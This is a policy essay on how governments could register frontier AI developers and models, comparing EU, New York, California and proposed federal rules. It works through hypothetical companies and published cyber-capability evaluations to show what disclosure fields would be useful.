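BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and its partners, scored highest, with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 got 27, GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, according to Tech Brew (2023). Anthropic, with 7, and the German company Aleph Alpha, with 5, scored lowest, as Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported. Most providers did badly on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. None of the ten explained why it had left certain risks unmitigated, although Parliament's text would have required this. OpenAI openly withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data from its report on the model, citing competition and safety.

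Most of the gaps came from providers' choices. Bommasani and colleagues took the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's grades on each requirement and got a total of 42, which means the two providers together had nearly met all twelve. Open developers tended to be frank about data and compute, while companies that sold access were better at explaining how they deployed their models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the compute used in the final training run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, with an average of 40.69 out of 100. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people used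 their models, and the effects of that use.

The fall in the average score from 58 to about 41 overstates the decline in transparency. In 2025, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* changed its indicators for the first time, making them stricter, and added four companies, all of which scored below average. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 operations) in 2024 but not in 2025, which changes in scoring can't explain. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which concluded that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities.

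The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best evidence that developers have the information. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and on average each company disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, sometimes including the compute it had used. Voluntary requests therefore work quite well with willing companies, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for 6 of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

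Both Stanford projects measured what the public knows, and governments may know more. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has drawn on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The EU also gets reports from the companies that signed its code of practice. These sources weaken the broad claim that governments know little, but governments may still lack particular facts. Hadfield notes that someone who tests a model through an API can't tell which filters the developer has added or whether it later changes the model. And when McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024, the UK institute was asking companies to share data voluntarily, so any company could decline.

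### What a filing could add

Developers don't fully understand their own models, which limits what a register can do, because they can't disclose what they don't know. Hadfield and her co-authors stress this lack of understanding, which is part of why they think governments should pay attention. They would ask a developer only for what it does know, including which tests it has run and what it found, without requiring any particular test.

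This keeps filing easy, but it gives companies a reason not to test, since a company that runs no tests can leave the field nearly empty and has no hazards to report. The best reply is that an official with everyone's filings can compare them. If four developers report testing whether their models help with biological weapons and Larkfield reports no such test, the official knows to call Larkfield. If one of the four found a danger that the others hadn't looked for, the official could ask them to look. No single developer can make these comparisons, because each sees only its own results. The comparisons do depend on developers filing honestly.

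A filing made just before public release also comes too late to tell an authority about risks that arise earlier. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could cause harm during testing, or if someone stole it, and they suggest that governments should eventually get information during development as well. They think this would currently require far more government staff and more cooperation from companies.

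Some developers would ignore the rule. Hadfield and colleagues expected that most developers who registered would mean no harm, and argued that the rule would help to expose those who did not register. That seems right for a company whose customers would have a legal reason to check that its model was registered. But a group that trained a model in secret for its own use would have no customers to report it, and the authority could not tell from the register whether such a model existed.

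### Whether officials could use it

Officials could use filings to check whether a developer was breaking export controls or existing laws on biological weapons, to find the right person to call after an accident, or to see which models a proposed rule would cover. Hadfield would also give them a much stronger power. Buyers would have to verify that a model was registered, so officials could quickly stop its commercial use by suspending its registration. The verification might happen each time a customer's software called the model. Suspension would work for a model on the developer's own servers, but it would do much less for one whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded, because, as McKernon and colleagues point out, nobody could then cut off access at a single point.

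Using the filings requires people who understand them. Bommasani and colleagues needed considerable technical expertise even to grade ten providers' public documents, and they urged the EU to give its enforcement agencies more staff and resources. Hadfield argues that the register would build expertise, because the office would hire specialists who would learn from the filings and advise other agencies. McKernon and colleagues want governments to keep the work in-house for this reason. As warnings against outsourcing it, they cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

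A duty to file doesn't itself fund staff, so the argument that a register builds expertise is plausible only where money for specialists comes with it. New York can bill the large developers for its office's costs, but the office made its first full-time appointment only in September 2026. The British institute shows that a government can assemble a capable technical staff, though it did so to test models rather than to review filings.

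### Cost, incumbents and licensing

Filing costs burden small firms most because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose lawyers and engineers spend $300,000 worth of time on a filing. That adds 0.5% to the cost of a model trained for $60 million, but 50% to the cost of one trained for $600,000. Parliament's list had no size threshold, so it was fully open to this objection. When McKernon and colleagues proposed their thresholds in 2024, no general-purpose model was known to have reached them, and only a handful of leading laboratories could build frontier models. The group warned, however, that start-ups might have to register later. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system for frontier AI, with lighter duties for smaller developers and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try things out under supervision.

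Large companies could benefit in other ways too. If buyers had to check registration, a cautious hospital might prefer a famous supplier to Larkfield, whose entry it had never seen. Large companies also have more staff to send to meetings about what the form should cover. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that incumbents could capture the body it proposes. It suggests waiting periods for people who move between industry and government, and panels that include other interests. Smaller companies may still be able to handle the disclosure work, since two of the three highest scorers in the 2025 Transparency Index, Writer and AI21 Labs, are far smaller than Google or Amazon. This evidence is limited, though, because both sell mainly to businesses and neither faced a fine for a wrong answer.

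Some statements by advocates of registration support opponents' fear that it will lead to licensing. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly called registration "an important foundational step" where policymakers want licences. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, compulsory audits and off-switches among the things it could make possible. Registration also becomes more like licensing if officials can suspend it. They need grounds for suspending a model, and once the law defines an unacceptable risk, registration starts to resemble a licence that every developer receives automatically but can lose.

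Advocates reply that better information could also show that stricter rules are unnecessary, and that a government without it may regulate hastily and badly after an accident. Bullock (2026) makes a related case for what he calls radical optionality, the idea that governments can improve their ability to respond later without significantly hindering progress. The advocates' reply is reasonable for someone undecided about licensing, but it won't persuade someone who is sure that licensing would be a mistake and expects officials to want it whatever the filings contain.

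### A test for each field

Whether the benefits outweigh the burden can't be settled for registers in general, because a form with fifty fields takes much more work to fill in than a form with five. It is easier to judge each field separately.

Suppose ten developers each register a model, and one of the models would give serious help to someone planning a biological attack. Testing a model costs the authority $1 million, and finding the dangerous one in time is worth $20 million (a figure that is much too low but keeps the arithmetic simple). If the authority knows nothing about the developers' own tests, it does best by testing all ten models, for a net benefit of $10 million. If the registration form has a field for test results, and accurate answers identify the dangerous model, the authority tests only that one, for a net benefit of $19 million. The field is therefore worth $9 million,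 or $900,000 per filing, and developers could probably fill it in for much less.

If the authority has no testers and no power to act on a bad result, it does nothing either way, and the field is worth nothing. The same is true if it would test all ten models regardless. A field is therefore worth requiring if its content would change an official decision, such as whether to test a model, open an investigation, warn another agency, suspend a registration or change a legal threshold, and if the better decision is worth more than the cost of the filing.

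McKernon and colleagues similarly leave out anything that doesn't clearly serve the register's goals. They exclude detailed information on hardware, such as the locations of data centres, because it could help a saboteur and has no clear immediate use for officials. But one of their goals is to build expertise in government, and officials might learn something from almost any fact about a model, so their rule is less strict than requiring a named decision that the information would serve.

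Requiring every field to have a known use may sometimes be too strict. Hadfield's main argument is that governments don't yet know enough about AI to say which facts will matter, and a field that looks useless today could turn out to be important. A legislature can allow for this by letting the authority add fields later, though this leaves developers with some uncertainty.

In the 2024 proposal, the field for training data passes the test easily. A developer that reports training mainly on genetic data may be subject to the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and an official would have good reason to send the filing to a biologist. The field for the number of layers is harder to defend. It might help an expert interpret the model's size, but it is difficult to think of anything an official would do differently on learning that Larkfield 4 had 120 layers instead of 80.

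## Identifying the developer and the model

A developer can easily report its name and address, which officials need to reach the company after an accident. But companies merge, rename their products and build new models from old ones, so the authority has to define what counts as one developer or one model before a register can be much use.

### New York's disclosure statement

The statement that large frontier developers must file in New York consists almost entirely of identifying information. Under the New York General Business Law, the developer gives every name it does business under, the address of its principal place of business and the address of each office in the state. A privately held developer also lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the preceding five years. A beneficial owner is the person who enjoys the benefits of ownership, even if the shares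 are in someone else's name. A publicly traded developer lists only holders of 50% or more.

Suppose Larkfield's revenue grows to $600 million a year, so the company has to file. Its two founders own 30% each, a pension fund owns 6%, a chip maker owns 4%, and another investor sold an 8% stake three years ago. The statement would name the founders, the pension fund and the former investor, but not the chip maker, which might have more influence over Larkfield than the pension fund does. If Larkfield then went public and each founder kept 25%, the list of owners would be empty. This gap probably matters little for companies listed in the United States, since holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally have to report to the securities regulator anyway.

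The main contact of the three listed on the form is responsible for receiving inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies. This may be the form's most useful field, because an official with an urgent question can contact that person directly.

A developer must renew its statement before the two years are up if it transfers ownership of a frontier model, even though none of the listed fields mentions a model. If Larkfield sold Larkfield 4 outright to an insurance company, it would have to renew its statement, but the form might have nowhere to report the sale. The insurer wouldn't have to file. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to, and the insurer has done neither. An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), treated the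 buyer of full rights in a model as that model's large developer, but the definitions now in law have no such rule.

DIGIT could fill some of these gaps itself. It can decide what information the statement must contain, and the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) also lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples include information after an incident and copies of safety frameworks. A list of each company's frontier models would be a modest addition by comparison.

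Laws can also differ on who counts as a model's developer. Suppose a bank pays Larkfield to train a model and sells it under the bank's own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the bank is the provider. In New York, Larkfield would be the developer because it did the training, though one could argue that the bank "initiated" it. When a consortium has a model built, the EU provider is usually the coordinator, but the Commission decides case by case. A website that only hosts a model someone else uploaded is not the provider.

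### Companies or models

A paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, offers some support for New York's decision to register companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI rules should apply to large developers as businesses and focus less on the properties of individual models. Dean Ball later joined the White House's science office.

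Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for using a developer's spending to decide whether it is covered, because training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved by using more computation on each answer. A few months later, the smaller o3-mini matched it in mathematics and coding, though it was unlikely to have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology, and officials can follow it without technical training. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one.

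Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm that would let a foreign government build its own powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for example if one is a very capable agent and the other is weaker but has information about biological weapons. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. With drugs, what the manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory doesn't usually make that pill more dangerous. That is why American law regulates drugs product by product but regulates many financial companies at the level of the firm.

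The comparison with banks fits a model that the developer runs on its own servers, where it can change the model or its safeguards at any time. The comparison fits less well once the developer has published the weights. The copies that other people have downloaded are rather like the pills, because the developer's later mistakes can't alter them.

The case for regulating companies is also stronger on who should file than on what they should report. Test results, compute totals and release dates apply to a particular version of a model. If Larkfield had five models on the market and one had helped someone carry out a cyberattack, an official warning customers would need to know which one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements may concern the properties of models, as long as they are part of broader rules for the company. Their spending rule would also miss some developers with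 powerful models. Larkfield trained Larkfield 4 while spending about $400 million a year, well below the rule's $1 billion threshold.

An authority can therefore register companies and still keep a record of models by having each company's entry list the models it has trained. Larkfield already knows the names, versions and release dates of its models, so the list would take perhaps an hour to write. New York comes close to this, but in two places. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires the transparency report on each deployed frontier model to include the model's release date and any general restrictions on its use, but doesn't require the developer to send DIGIT a copy. Anyone who wanted a list of New York's frontier models would have to compile it from each company's website.

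### Versions, and one model with two names

A list of models is only useful if companies count their models in the same way. For example, a developer called Larkfield might release Larkfield 3, improve the model's coding ability and call the result Larkfield 3.5. Whether Larkfield has to prepare new documents depends on whether it describes these as one model or two.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, in which it learns its general abilities from a huge body of data. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of that same life. Larkfield 3 and Larkfield 3.5 would therefore share one file, which Larkfield would have to keep up to date. Larkfield 4 would need its own file because it came from a new pre-training run. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement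 on them.

This approach prevents a company from avoiding its duties by renaming a model. Further training after release also adds to the model's total computation, so the provider has to monitor whether the total passes 10^25 operations. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell from a version number whether there was a new pre-training run. A single file may also cover versions that behave very differently, including some still used by customers who haven't upgraded.

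New York requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but lets developers decide what qualifies. Two companies could make the same change to their models and lawfully disagree about whether it requires a new report. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so the public may not know how they decide. McKernon and colleagues' 20% rule for new versions would be easier to check, although a 20% increase in a dangerous capability is hard to measure.

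A version number isn't enough to identify a model. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, states that Fable and Mythos "are the same underlying model", but access to them differs. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

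On the Commission's reading, these are one model and need one file. But a file that described only the shared model would omit which requests each product will carry out, the main thing a buyer or an official wants to know. If the register listed Fable and Mythos separately without linking them, an official investigating a theft of Mythos's weights might not realise that Fable runs on the same ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, sensibly describes them in one document as "two configurations" of a model. New York would accept such a document as a transparency report if it contained the required information.

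A product can also use more than one model. When Anthropic launched the first of these products, Fable 5, it had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some sensitive topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Someone who tested Fable 5 on biology might therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 without meaning to.

These details matter when a government wants to stop a model. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that earlier Fable and Mythos models were pulled because of government directives. Such an order must specify whether it covers the underlying model in every form or only the version without certain safeguards. A good register would have one entry for the underlying model and list each product under it, with the product's safeguards, who can access it, and any other model that answers in its place.

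### A start-up that fine-tunes an open model

The European Commission's rule that later changes don't create a new model applies only to changes made by the original provider or on its behalf. Suppose Larkfield publishes the weights of Larkfield 3, and Pellam, an invented start-up in Dublin, fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on medical records. Pellam becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

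A third of the original training compute is a lot for a modification. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so using a third of the compute means training on roughly a third as much data as the original developer. If Larkfield trained Larkfield 3 on 12 trillion tokens, Pellam would need about 4 trillion to reach a third. A start-up adapting a model to medical records would normally use a tiny fraction of that. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

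If Pellam can't reasonably find out or estimate how much compute Larkfield used, the Commission replaces the original figure with a legal threshold. It uses a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10^23 operations.

| Original model | Limit if its compute is known | Limit if it is unknown |
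|---|---|---|
| Larkfield 3, with systemic risk (2 × 10^25 operations) | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| A model without systemic risk (8 × 10^24 operations) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Pellam could modify Larkfield 3 with 5 × 10^24 operations and stay below the limit if it knew the model's original training compute, but it would be above the limit if it didn't. For the smaller model in the table, the limit is 80 times lower when the training compute is unknown. A developer that keeps a model's training compute secret can therefore create legal duties for companies that modify the model.

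If Pellam did become a provider, its documentation would need to cover only the modification. Its copyright policy and public data summary would need to cover only the data it had added. Because Larkfield 3 is a model with systemic risk, the Commission would presume that Pellam's version is one too. Pellam would have to notify the Commission, assess systemic risks and reduce them. The Commission's reason is that Larkfield couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks.

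The one-third figure works less well for small changes that have serious effects. Pellam might use very little computation to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Since the figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that Pellam had significantly changed the systemic risk and was now a provider. But the Commission would first have to learn that the modified model existed, and Pellam would have had little reason to think it needed to report anything.

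If Pellam had instead fine-tuned the model through Larkfield's API and never held the weights, the Commission would decide case by case who had modified it. Control over the weights may be an important factor, and it would suggest that Larkfield had modified the model. The fine-tuned version would then be part of Larkfield 3's lifecycle.

Pellam would probably have no duties in New York even if it started from Larkfield 4, which is above the state's threshold. New York counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning when it classifies a model, so Pellam's version might well be a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, and Pellam used far fewer. New York could therefore have a frontier model for which nobody has to publish a transparency report.

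### A model distilled from another company's model

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a more capable one. Suppose Quillon, another invented company, buys API access to Larkfield 4, collects millions of answers and trains its own model on them. This takes 5 × 10^24 operations in all, including those needed to generate the answers. Quillon's model performs almost as well as Larkfield 4 on many tasks.

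Quillon doesn't use Larkfield 4's weights, so it appears to be the provider of a new model rather than a modifier of an old one. It doesn't have to count the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train Larkfield 4, because the Commission excludes the training of a parent model used in distillation. Its total is therefore below 10^25 operations, and it doesn't have to notify anyone. Its technical documentation should explain where the training data came from, so an official who requested the documentation could discover the connection to Larkfield 4.

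A 2025 New York bill contained a stricter rule. It would have treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computation for its final training run cost more than $5 million. The definitions now in New York law omit this rule, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's definition doesn't include distillation either. Even that rule would not have covered Quillon, because the bill's duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models. The rule would mostly have covered small models made by large laboratories, such as a cheaper version of Larkfield 4 if Larkfield were a much richer company.

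Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best for the large laboratories' own distilled models, because a rule based on a company's spending covers the company whichever of its models is the most dangerous. The rule does not cover Quillon, which is small and has spent little.

A field for a model's ancestry would help with both kinds of derived model. The developer would name any model whose weights it started from and any whose answers it deliberately used in training. If testers found a serious flaw in Larkfield 4, officials could look up the models built from it and ask their developers to check for the same flaw. Pellam could fill in the field easily, but Quillon might be less forthcoming, especially if Larkfield's terms of service prohibited using its models' answers to train a competing model.

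## Describing capabilities and limitations

Officials need a description of what a model can and can't do, because its name, its size and the model it was built from don't show how well it writes software or whether it could break into a hospital's network. Quillon's model performs almost as well as Larkfield 4 on many tasks, although Quillon used a small fraction of the computation. The European Parliament asked for such a description in 2023, but its form did not define "capabilities" or "limitations".

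A capability is something a model can do when a skilled person prompts it well and gives it suitable tools. Larkfield 4 has the capability to break into a small company's network if it succeeds when an expert sets up the attempt, even if ordinary users never manage it. A tendency, or propensity, is what the model is inclined to do in normal use. Larkfield 4 might refuse almost every request to attack a network and still be able to carry out the attack. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two, listing a material change in a model's "capabilities and/or propensities" among the reasons for a company to reassess its safety framework.

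A model's intended use is what its developer chooses to offer it for. Larkfield can market its model for customer service whatever else the model can do. Risk depends on the model's capabilities, but also on who has access, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. The same hacking skill poses more risk in a model that anyone can download than in one that only vetted security firms can use.

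Testers have to decide whether they are measuring capability or tendency. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the safeguards on the American models they used for comparison, because refusals would have hidden what those models could do. With the safeguards on, they would have measured a mixture of capability and tendency.

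A limitation is a task that a model can't do, or does unreliably, under stated conditions. The same assessment included 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run commands of their choice on the target, with any of these flaws. The most capable models achieved it with 20 of the 41 on average. A rule against using a model for medical diagnosis is a restriction rather than a limitation, since the model may be excellent at diagnosis. A company that lists the rule as a limitation hasn't disclosed how well the model diagnoses.

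### Why a description needs a date and conditions

Tools can change a model's capabilities more than any wording in the prompt. With only a chat window, Larkfield 4 can describe an attack on a network. If it can also run programs, it can try the attack, read the error messages and try again. The code's signatories therefore accept that they should consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

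The computing time available when a model is used matters because the model can reason for longer or make more attempts. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

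It would be true to write either that Kimi K3 can complete this attack or that it usually fails. If the chance of success is 10% and attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). The 10% is uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. An official needs to know the number of attempts and the token limit to interpret either statement. The official also needs to know that the test network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

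Failures are especially sensitive to prompting. A tester who tries one poorly written prompt without success has learned little about the model, so a claim that the model can't do something should include how hard the testers tried.

Further training can make a description obsolete within months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as the old one and differs mainly in its later training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of the new model solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A description from July would therefore have badly misled anyone who applied it to the October model. The improvement took a well-equipped laboratory and a great deal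 of computation, so it doesn't show that a start-up like Pellam could do the same cheaply.

A usable description gives the exact version, the date, the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and whether the safeguards were on. It should also include any further training the model received before testing.

### What the capability fields require

Most of the main laws require developers to describe what a model is for, but none has a field in which they must tell an authority directly what it can do.

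In the EU, Annex XI, as published by Prighter, requires the technical documentation to give "the tasks that the model is intended to perform" and the types of AI system that can include the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani, provides a form for companies to fill in with this information. The developer describes the intended uses or, if it prefers, the restricted and prohibited ones in about 200 words, and the kinds of system the model can or shouldn't be used in, in up to 300 words. The form has boxes for text, images, audio and video, but none for capabilities.

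Larkfield could fill in the field on intended uses with "writing, translation, programming assistance and customer support". The entry would be accurate but would also fit nearly every language model on the market. If the licence for an open model made it impossible to specify intended or prohibited uses, the developer could enter "N/A".

If companies building products on a model need more information for a good understanding of the "capabilities and limitations" relevant to their product, a developer that has signed the code must normally supply it within 14 days. The AI Office can also request more information if its work requires it. But an official with no particular concern may not know what to ask, whereas a hospital planning a product can ask about the tasks it wants the model to do.

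California and New York require a report on each new frontier model. Every frontier developer must list the model's languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions, as Davis Wright Tremaine set out for New York. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. These summaries can reveal a good deal about dangerous capabilities, but the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A summary might therefore omit a model's ability to defraud pensioners one at a time.

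The press release on the federal FRONTIER Act from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), refers to "model cards", and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts capabilities first among the contents of the transparency report. But PolicyRisk's outline of the bill lists only intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and third-party involvement. If Congress wants developers to describe capabilities, it would be safer to name them in the bill's list, since a court would apply the text of the act and not the sponsors' summary.

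| Rule | What the developer must describe | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Intended tasks; types of system the model can go into | AI Office, on request |
| EU information for companies building on the model | The same, plus what they need to understand capabilities and limitations | Those companies |
| California and New York, all frontier developers | Languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | The public |
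| California and New York, large frontier developers | The above, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The public |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments, third-party involvement | The public; full version to the Under Secretary |

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, deals with capability in another document, the large developer's safety framework. The framework must explain which thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it assesses each model against them. It describes the developer's method, so a reader would have to look elsewhere for the result for a particular model.

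The bill would also require a new report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and allowing users to fine-tune the model. If Larkfield trained Larkfield 4 for another three months and offered it through the same API, the model might become far better at hacking with no obvious change in deployment. Larkfield might have to report it as a new model instead, but the definition is open to dispute. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria, and could use them to settle the matter.

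### How capability decides a model's legal status in the EU

The AI Act classifies models by capability and uses training compute only as a proxy. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to Recital 111, in the text published by Mishcon, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

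The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute (or the cost, time or energy of training) and the kinds of input and output. It also lists benchmark results and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, as well as the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access. Only the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations measures capability directly. The Commission can update the list without a new law.

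Quillon's model is a good test of these criteria because its benchmark results would be almost as good as Larkfield 4's, although it took one-sixtieth of the computation and may also look modest in parameters and data. The Commission could designate the model based on those results, especially if many businesses used it. It could also argue that Quillon should have notified the Commission, since Article 52 ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities and not to the compute figure. But a company below the compute threshold has little reason to check whether its model has such capabilities, so the Commission would probably have to find the model and justify the designation itself.

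If a model is above the threshold, as Larkfield 3 is, a provider that wants to keep it out of the systemic-risk class must include in its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the arguments fall short, the European Commission must reject them, and the model is classed as having systemic risk.

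Larkfield's best evidence would be well-documented limitations. It could show, for example, that Larkfield 3, even with good tools and many attempts, fails at hacking and biology tasks that the leading models complete. A quick test in a chat window would prove very little. The argument may also become easier to make as a model ages, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission shouldn't excuse every model that has fallen behind.

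A provider making this argument has an incentive to make its model look limited to officials but as capable as possible to customers. An official judging Larkfield's notification would do well to read the company's advertisements alongside it.

### Forecasting the next risk tier

The code of practice also requires companies to describe capabilities their models don't have yet. Signatories divide each major risk into tiers, defined largely by what a model can do. Larkfield might put a model in cyber tier 1 if it can exploit known flaws with human help, in tier 2 if it can attack a small, poorly defended network alone, and in tier 3 if it can attack a small, well-defended one alone.

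For each such risk, the company must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. Suppose Larkfield 4 is in tier 2. Larkfield could forecast a 20% chance of reaching tier 3 by June 2027, 50% by the end of that year and 80% by the end of 2028. Samwald and colleagues allow date ranges as well as probabilities. Companies may draw on surveys or on estimates made jointly with other developers, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

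Larkfield is forecasting when it will have the model, which may be months before it sells access. An official who read the forecast could hire testers in early 2027, or ask power companies to fix their weakest systems first. The official would have no time for either if Larkfield described the model only at launch.

The forecast is part of the company's safety framework. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office gets unredacted access within five business days of the confirmation. It might therefore see a company's first forecast only about a week before the company launches its first model, although the forecast would still be useful for later models.

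The main weakness is that each company defines its own tiers. If Larkfield expects to reach its tier 3 in 2027 and a rival expects to reach its own in 2029, the rival's tier 3 may just require more capability. Under the code, information about future developments is also "subject to change", so a forecast isn't a promise. Companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if a model's capabilities change materially. Officials could keep the old forecasts and check them against what happened. If a company gave ten separate events a 20% chance each and eight occurred, its next forecasts would deserve less trust.

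### Two entries for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights. A version trained with this material scored 90.5% on Moonshot's hacking test, while the released model scored 81%.

If Moonshot had to describe the model in a public register, it could write an entry like this invented one:

> Kimi K3.1 Pro is a general-purpose model with excellent coding and reasoning abilities, suitable for software development, research and office work. Moonshot has reduced its offensive cyber capabilities to limit misuse.

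The last sentence is true, and it closely resembles what the press reported. In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Baptista (2026) wrote for Reuters that the company had "reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its newest model". An official who read only this might well conclude that the new model was less dangerous than the old one and give it low priority for testing.

A more useful entry would contain figures that Moonshot had already made public:

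> This entry describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as of 23 October 2026. Moonshot plans to publish the model's weights by 4 November. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the model solves 81% of tasks, compared with 33.3% for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%. One limitation is that the model remains behind the best closed models at this kind of work.

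To complete this entry, Moonshot would need to add the tools, computing budget and number of attempts behind each figure, and say whether anyone had tried to restore the lost ability with further training. Even so, the entry leads to quite different conclusions. The new model solved nearly two and a half times as many tasks as Kimi K3. The removal took away 9.5 of the 57.2 points the score would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. But it also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker who needs many steps in a row to succeed.

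Unlike the vague entry, the useful one would help an official decide how to respond. The official could test the model at once and warn the people who defend hospitals and banks. They would have twelve days to do this before the planned release of the weights, after which nobody could recall the copies. The figure for DeepSeek's model weakens the case for more drastic action, since attackers could already get an open model that scored slightly higher on the same test.

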